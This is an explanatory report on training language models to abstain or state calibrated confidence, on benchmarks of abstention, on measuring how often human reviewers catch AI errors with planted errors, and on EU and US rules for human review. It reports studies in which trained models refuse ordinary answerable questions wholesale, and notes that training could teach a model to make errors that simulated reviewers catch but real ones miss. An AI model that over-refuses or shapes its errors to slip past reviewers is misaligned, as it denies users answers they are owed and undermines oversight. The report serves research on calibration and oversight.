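Training the model on examples of refusal removed two thirds of its wrong answers, but also more than a third of its right ones. The trained model also refused too often on other material. It abstained on 87.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions, although the original model had answered 81.7% of them correctly. It seems to have learned to refuse in general more than to recognise what it didn't know.

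### Rewards with a penalty for errors

In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error when abstaining scores better than answering. It generates a group of answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When training rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining altogether. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it made the fewest mistakes in the table but also gave fewer right answers than before training.

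Gao and colleagues trace that loss to what they call an abstention trap. Early in training, many groups of replies contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Abstaining scores best in these groups, so the model shifts towards it before it has learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more. When the researchers updated the model on small batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question.

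The paper's own method rewards abstention only if none of the answers in the group is right. If even one is right, abstaining is penalized as much as an error, which encourages guessing on questions that the model gets right only occasionally. For the first part of training, half the questions use a reward for right answers only, which keeps the model attempting answers. Compared with the plain penalty, the method produced 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. For advice about a blood thinner, the more cautious model, trained with the plain penalty, would be the better choice.

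The collapse into abstention can affect even questions that the model answers well. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a mix of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. On 500 of the easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

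The model learned one general tendency to answer or refuse, so the penalties on hard questions also made it less likely to answer easy ones. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps and in a single run.

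According to Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse happens only if answering every question in the mixture loses points on average, and they built their mixture to meet that condition. Other teams adjust the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is likely to get wrong, and penalises the model when it drifts towards refusing everything.

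*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model full marks for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model that never answered would get a perfect score under that rule alone, but the trained model still answered about 45% of the questions in the PopQA test. It mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though most of its answers were still wrong.

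### Adding a calibration score to correctness

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving someone else to decide which answers to use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a reward they call RLCR. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

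The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. A right answer gets 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

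The reward needs both correctness and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, has a similar flaw even when combined with correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

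Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text, and for two thirds of the questions they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Right, training task | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
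|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| With the calibration score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Calibration became almost perfect on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Its confidence was only a moderate guide to which answers were wrong, with an AUC of 0.69 on the training task. Training only for right answers gave an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

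When the researchers first showed a maths model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

Che and colleagues recommend the same general approach to fix collapse, but with more weight on correctness. A model that must always answer can't gradually stop answering, and whoever deploys it can set the confidence threshold afterwards. In their small model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to around 80% during training, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They measured confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also scoring the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

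### One model that follows any target

A hospital might prefer to put the target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. When Wu and others trained a model this way, it behaved almost identically whatever target they gave it. The likely reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), is that GRPO, a popular training method, divides the rewards in each group by their spread.

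Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half abstain. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 50% or −9 with a target of 90%. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, which turns the rewards into −1 and +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty makes no difference. Che and colleagues describe a related effect. When a model rarely answers, the same division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%.

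He and colleagues left out the division and gradually shrank the rewards at high targets, so that the largest penalties didn't outweigh the rest. Their smaller model then followed the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%.

At the highest target, accuracy still falls nine points short. On a test of obscure facts, even the larger model missed the target by an average of 37 points. Models therefore do not reliably meet an accuracy target given in the prompt, so a hospital would have to measure the accuracy it actually gets.

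Neither approach is clearly better. On a score that subtracts points for errors, the larger model with targets did better than one trained with RLCR (0.261 against 0.236), but the smaller model with targets did worse (0.214 against 0.235). The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so nobody could set a threshold between 80% and 90%, while the model with targets responded to changes of one percentage point.

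### Unanswerable questions and current models

Abstention matters both when the model lacks knowledge and when nobody could answer the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that are unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

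The researchers tested 20 models, and larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. They compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, even in maths and science. More time to reason made answers more accurate but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

The reasoning text often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, so a reviewer who saw only the answer would miss them. A prompt that listed situations in which to abstain helped and caused little needless abstention. However, all of these models are now old, and what counted as abstaining was decided by an AI judge that agreed with people 88% of the time.

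Some current tests penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models on factual questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In its autumn 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, although Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or answered in part | Net score |
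|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

When Fable did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time. Carbon did so 11% of the time, and Argon, another Gemini model, only 4%. If each error carried a 5-point penalty, Carbon would gain about 35 points per 100 questions and Fable would lose about 42, though either might abstain more often if the instructions stated the penalty.

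A model that abstains often may still be bad at choosing when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The abstention rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra when the right answer was among the options. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Abstention rates depended far more on the model than on whether the options included a right answer.

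*AgentAbstain* (2026) scores agents on acting when they should and holding back when they should not act. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.4% of the tasks that called for action and held back in 65.2% of the others. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.1% and 79.0%. The tasks come in pairs, and each model got both halves right about 59% of the time, though either kind of task alone would have made one model look clearly better.

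### An illustration: the threshold when someone reviews the answer

Under the penalty rule, every wrong answer counts as harmful. But a reviewer who sees the answer before anyone acts on it may catch the error. The following calculation adapts the rule to that case, using invented values.

A right recommendation is worth 1. An error that the reviewer misses costs 5, and an error that she catches costs nothing. An abstention is worth 0, and each review costs 0.1 in staff time. If p is the chance that the recommendation is right and c is the catch rate, giving a recommendation is worth

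p − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × 5 − 0.1.

This is above zero when

p > ((1 − c) × 5 + 0.1) / (1 + (1 − c) × 5).

| Catch rate | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| No reviewer and no review cost | 83% |
| 13.6% | 83% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% |

If a reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, as the paid testers who approved a coding agent's commands did, the system needs to be as confident in its advice as if nobody were checking, because the few errors she catches barely make up for the time she spends. If she catches 90% of errors, the system is useful in many more cases, because it can safely show her advice that is more likely to be wrong than right.

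The formula assumes that reviewers never reject correct advice. If they reject 10% of it, the threshold at a 60% catch rate rises from 70% to 72%. The value of an abstention affects the threshold more. When the system abstains, the duty doctor may need twenty minutes to read the file herself. Subtracting 0.3 from the value of an abstention to account for this lowers the threshold to 60%.

Doctors may also catch some kinds of error much more often than others, which a single catch rate does not show. Suppose they catch 90% of misread kidney results, because the lab record is one click away, but only 10% of errors in which the system overlooked a letter in a 300-page file. To recommend stopping dabigatran, the system then needs to be only 40% sure if the main risk is a misread result, but 84% sure if the main risk is a missed letter. A system that is 80% sure should therefore make the recommendation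 in the first case and abstain in the second.

### Rewarding the outcome after review

If people will review a model's advice, the training reward should also reflect what happens after the review. With the values above, a right recommendation would score 0.9, an abstention 0, a misread kidney result −0.6, and an overlooked letter −4.6. The developer needs to know the right answer, the type of each error, and how often doctors catch that type, but doctors don't have to read every training answer.

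Ordinary training on human ratings rewards an error that the rater misses as if it were a right answer, whereas this method treats a missed error as the worst outcome. If real reviewers judged the answers during training, the model would also get a higher reward for making its errors easy to spot. Setting a fixed catch rate for each type of error doesn't create that incentive, because the model's wording has no effect on the reward.

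The training studies described above did not use such a reward. Damani et al., He et al. and Che et al. graded answers automatically against known ones, and Gao et al. had a language model do the comparison. Learning to defer comes closer because it can use clinicians' past decisions, but it usually assumes that nobody checks the cases the AI keeps.

Measured catch rates can also go out of date during training. In the programming experiment by Wen's team, training the model cut reviewers' catch rate from about 70% to 52%. With the values used here, the confidence the model needed before answering would have risen from 64% to 73%, so a reward based on the old rate would have encouraged it to answer too often.

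If a model gets better at saying it does not know, people could catch a smaller share of its errors, because they have less reason to check when errors are rarer. If that share fell from 60% to 40%, the confidence the model needs before it answers would rise from 70% to 78%. The developer would then have to measure the share again and adjust the reward, perhaps several times.

Replacing the doctor with a simulated reviewer, such as a second language model told to check each recommendation in a limited time, would be much cheaper. But a simulated reviewer doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and it may read a 300-page file that a doctor would never open. It may also react to an abstention differently from people, such as the clinicians who withheld needed treatments when the software deferred to them. And it lacks what a doctor learns at the bedside, so it may miss errors that she would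 catch.

Developers would have to check the simulation against real reviewers, as with the small verifier that stood in for hurried contractors. Here they would compare catch rates for each type of error. They would need to repeat the comparison after training, because the model may have learned to make errors that the simulation catches but real reviewers miss.

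## Airport X-ray screening: testing reviewers with planted errors

To find out how often reviewers catch errors, someone has to show them known errors. Airports do this routinely. A screener looks at the X-ray image of each bag for a few seconds and either clears the bag or sends it for a search. Most screeners never see a real bomb, so you can't tell from their ordinary results whether they would notice one.

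### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which scans contain a projected threat. If she flags one, the software displays a message that the threat was not real, and she judges the bag again with the image removed. If she clears the bag, the software shows her what she missed. It records her response in both cases.

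*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require threat image projection (TIP), and that airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. The records give a catch rate for each screener, but to interpret it, the airport also needs to know how often she stops harmless bags.

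TIP measures how well screeners detect the images in its library, which may differ from how well they would detect a real threat. Some projections contain artefacts, visual flaws from combining two images, and others show a scenario that would not occur in a real bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample, they found artefacts in 24% of the images. A screener who learns to spot these flaws will get a higher catch rate without getting any better at finding bombs. She may also recognise images she has seen before. TIP also cannot test whether she would detect a kind of weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

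### Why people miss rare targets

TIP also makes threats more common, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment on it, which Wolfe and others published in 2005. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, although the targets were no harder to see.

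People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that they look at fewer objects in each image, catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that in some circumstances people also get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon out of habit.

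Screening differs from the older vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on. In those experiments, the signal was brief, so an observer whose mind wandered could miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the person decides to move on.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and US Transportation Security Administration officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure appears to come from undercover tests of whole US checkpoints, so the rarity of weapons is probably not the only cause.

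Wolfe and others tried seven ways to help people catch rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing people to respond more slowly and adding a second, more common kind of target. The catch rate rose only when they mixed into the ordinary work a burst of images with many targets and gave feedback on each answer. This also raised false alarms. An airport may accept this because an extra bag search takes a minute or two, but a doctor who becomes more willing to reject any advice will also reject more good advice.

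Forcing people to slow down failed, so making reviewers wait before they approve an AI recommendation may not help. People can spend the extra seconds without looking at anything new.

Rewards seem to help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity mattered more than reward. The 2025 paper on motivation found that false feedback reduced the effect, but an employer couldn't realistically keep telling staff about mistakes they had not made. In breast screening, inserting known cancers among the images did not improve sensitivity over double reading, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

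A doctor who checks advice that is right 99% of the time is, like the screener, looking for something rare. Checking a lab value is not a visual search, so the size of the effect may be quite different. But a test full of errors will probably still make reviewers look better at catching them than they are in practice.

### What an approval log leaves out

Many organisations don't plant errors and rely on a log of what their reviewers approved. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The log would show 950 approvals if the reviewer rejected exactly the 50 wrong ones. It would also show 950 if she rejected 50 at random, although she would then probably have caught only two or three errors and rejected 47 or 48 good recommendations.

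The approval rate depends on both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so it isn't enough to work out either one. Measuring the time spent on each item as well helps only a little. It can help identify someone who approves a 300-page file in two seconds, but the reviewers in the experiment by Wen's team used their full three minutes and still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Separating the two rates requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and for some kinds of work this is difficult. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. An outsider testing the people who review such a system would often struggle to establish which of its claims were false.

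### A test for AI recommendations

A hospital could adapt TIP to test the doctors who check advice about dabigatran. It would plant recommendations known to be wrong among sound ones and show them all on the normal screen. The doctors would have their usual four minutes and their usual access to the lab record and the pharmacist. A test without a time limit wouldn't show how well they catch errors on the ward.

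The seeded errors should be mistakes the model has made. An invented error can be too easy to spot, like a projected gun with a visible outline, or it can lack the fluent but mistaken reasoning that makes a real error convincing. The hospital should also avoid using only errors that staff reported, because those are the ones somebody noticed. It can get a fairer sample by picking past recommendations at random and having an expert redo each one. If each takes twenty minutes and 5% are wrong, finding 96 real errors would take about 640 hours. The hospital can save some of that time where later events, such as a repeat blood test, showed the right answer.

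It could also show the same ten errors to ten doctors. That gives 100 judgments for much less work, but the result would apply only to those ten errors.

Besides the catch rate and the false rejection rate, the hospital should measure how many minutes doctors spend on each item, from opening it to the final decision, including calls and searches. It should also measure the workload from abstentions, which is the number of cases the system declines multiplied by the time each one then takes.

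The work of handling cases the system declines is easy to forget. If the system gives advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor spends four minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 60 hours. The 100 cases it declines take twenty minutes each, which adds 33 hours. If the developer makes the system more cautious and it declines 200 cases, the total rises from 93 hours to 120. The catch rate might still improve, simply because the hardest cases now go to someone else.

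### How many errors the test needs

The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. If c is the expected catch rate and m the acceptable margin of error, the number needed for 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m².

For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 96 errors. If the doctors catch 48 of them, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many errors.

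Comparing two displays takes even more planted errors. The hospital would need nearly 400 per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. The Microsoft study of agent logs had 24 wrong results per display, so each catch rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent. If some doctors are consistently better than others, 96 errors shared among a few doctors provide less information than the formula implies. The hospital also can't use the test to rank individual doctors, because a doctor who catches three of five errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. TIP can assess individual screeners because it keeps collecting results during ordinary work.

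### Realistic rarity against enough errors to count

A test with a realistic error rate needs many sound recommendations for each wrong one. The table shows how much work it takes to collect 96 judgments of wrong recommendations if each item takes four minutes.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Items to review | Hours of doctors' time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 32 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 128 |
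| 1% | 9,600 | 640 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 6,400 |

A test in which half the items are wrong could be finished in a day, but it could also overstate how many errors doctors catch in practice. If the hospital's doctors behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they would catch 93% of the errors in the test but only 70% in practice. A hospital that relied on the test would expect doctors to miss 7 of every 100 errors, when they would actually miss 30.

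Anthropic kept errors rare in its coding experiment by planting a single dangerous command in each session, and therefore needed 1,053 people.

Seeding errors into ordinary work takes much less extra time, because the doctors have to review the sound recommendations anyway. Suppose 30 doctors each review 20 recommendations a day and 1 in 100 of those is a seeded error. The hospital would collect 96 judgments in 16 working days, with about six and a half hours of extra reviewing. If the model's own error rate is 1%, seeding roughly doubles the errors the doctors see, but errors still make up only about 2% of recommendations.

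Live seeding is riskier in a hospital than at an airport. The software can block a planted recommendation that a doctor approves, but it can't stop her from phoning the ward about it first. Using fictional patients avoids this, though doctors may recognise that they are fictional. Doctors may also check more carefully because they know about the seeded errors and learn at once when they miss one, in which case the measured catch rate would hold only as long as the seeding continues.

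If the hospital can't plant errors in live work, it could test one group of reviewers at an error rate of 20% and a smaller group at 2%. The estimate from the smaller group would be imprecise, but if that group caught a much lower share of the errors, the gap would show roughly how much the first estimate overstates detection when errors are rare.

### The person alone and the AI alone

To learn whether the review is worth having, the hospital needs more than a precise catch rate. It also needs to compare the results with review to the results when doctors work without the AI and when the AI's recommendations are followed automatically.

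The main evidence for using both a person and an AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a synthesis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better.

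The second comparison is demanding because the winner of each experiment is chosen afterwards, and an organisation may not know in advance which that will be. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have changed a great deal since, but newer results fit the pattern. Khanna and colleagues found that medical students given ChatGPT's advice and explanations did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. In the fact-checking study, people and the AI together beat the AI alone because software gave people only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was low.

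A hypothetical result from the dabigatran test shows why one comparison is not enough. Of 1,920 recommendations, 96 are wrong. The doctors reject 48 of the wrong recommendations and 91 of the 1,824 correct ones. Each rejection reverses the decision about the drug.

| | Right decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone, in four minutes | 1,632 | 85.0% |
| AI alone | 1,824 | 95.0% |
| Doctors reviewing the AI | 1,781 | 92.8% |

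Doctors working with the AI appear to do better than doctors alone, but their review adds more errors than it removes from the AI's recommendations. The review could still be worthwhile if the errors the doctors catch are about twice as harmful as the ones they add. The hospital could also send every rejected recommendation to a pharmacist, who might restore most of the 91 sound ones.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the heart-sound experiment, comparing the physicians only with the failing AI would have made their oversight look successful, although their judgments were worse than unaided judgments of the same recordings.

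### What the law requires of human review

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is weak protection, given that Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

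Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch the AI's errors, and it does not require anyone to measure that rate. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the AI system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A buyer can therefore learn how accurate the AI is, but not how often reviewers catch its errors.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments. Even separate checks don't guarantee independent judgments if both people see the same high-confidence match first.

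These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Colorado's rules cover what a reviewer does in more detail. The attorney general adopted them on November 19, 2026, to implement a state law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If an AI tool scores or ranks a person and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision, and the law's duties apply.

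The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that she analysed substantial information other than the AI's output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own conclusion. In the rules' example, the employer can probably rebut it if the hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, even though she also saw the AI's scores. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the list.

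So a time budget is part of the legal evidence, which is unusual and sensible. A judgment recorded before the AI's score appears would also be useful evidence, although the heart-sound experiment shows that people may abandon such judgments. The list also lets an employer point to a decision that went against the AI's output, but this evidence is more doubtful, because a manager who overruled the AI at random would produce many such decisions. Like an approval log, a record of disagreements does not show whether the reviewer's decisions were right.

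The Colorado Department of Law's official August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came closer to requiring measurement. It said that developers should explain how to monitor a tool, including by collecting and analysing aggregate data where appropriate. Results from planted-error tests would fit that description, but so would a count of approvals.

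Rejected candidates can also ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. According to Staney, the employer must then complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI. This second reviewer has far more time than the first but sees only the cases in which someone complained, and a candidate whom the AI wrongly recommended won't complain.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, use a shorter test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the tool does not count as replacing human judgment and most of the duties do not apply. Both states therefore give companies a reason to document their reviews, but neither test depends on how many errors the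 reviewers catch.

Businesses have objected to Colorado's approach. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state should narrow the presumption to match the law, and that it had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Staney reports that a court order has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI.

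The law itself may leave a larger gap. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. That exclusion could cover an AI tool that omits a professional licence from its summary of a job application, even though the recruiter who reads the summary has almost no chance of noticing the omission.
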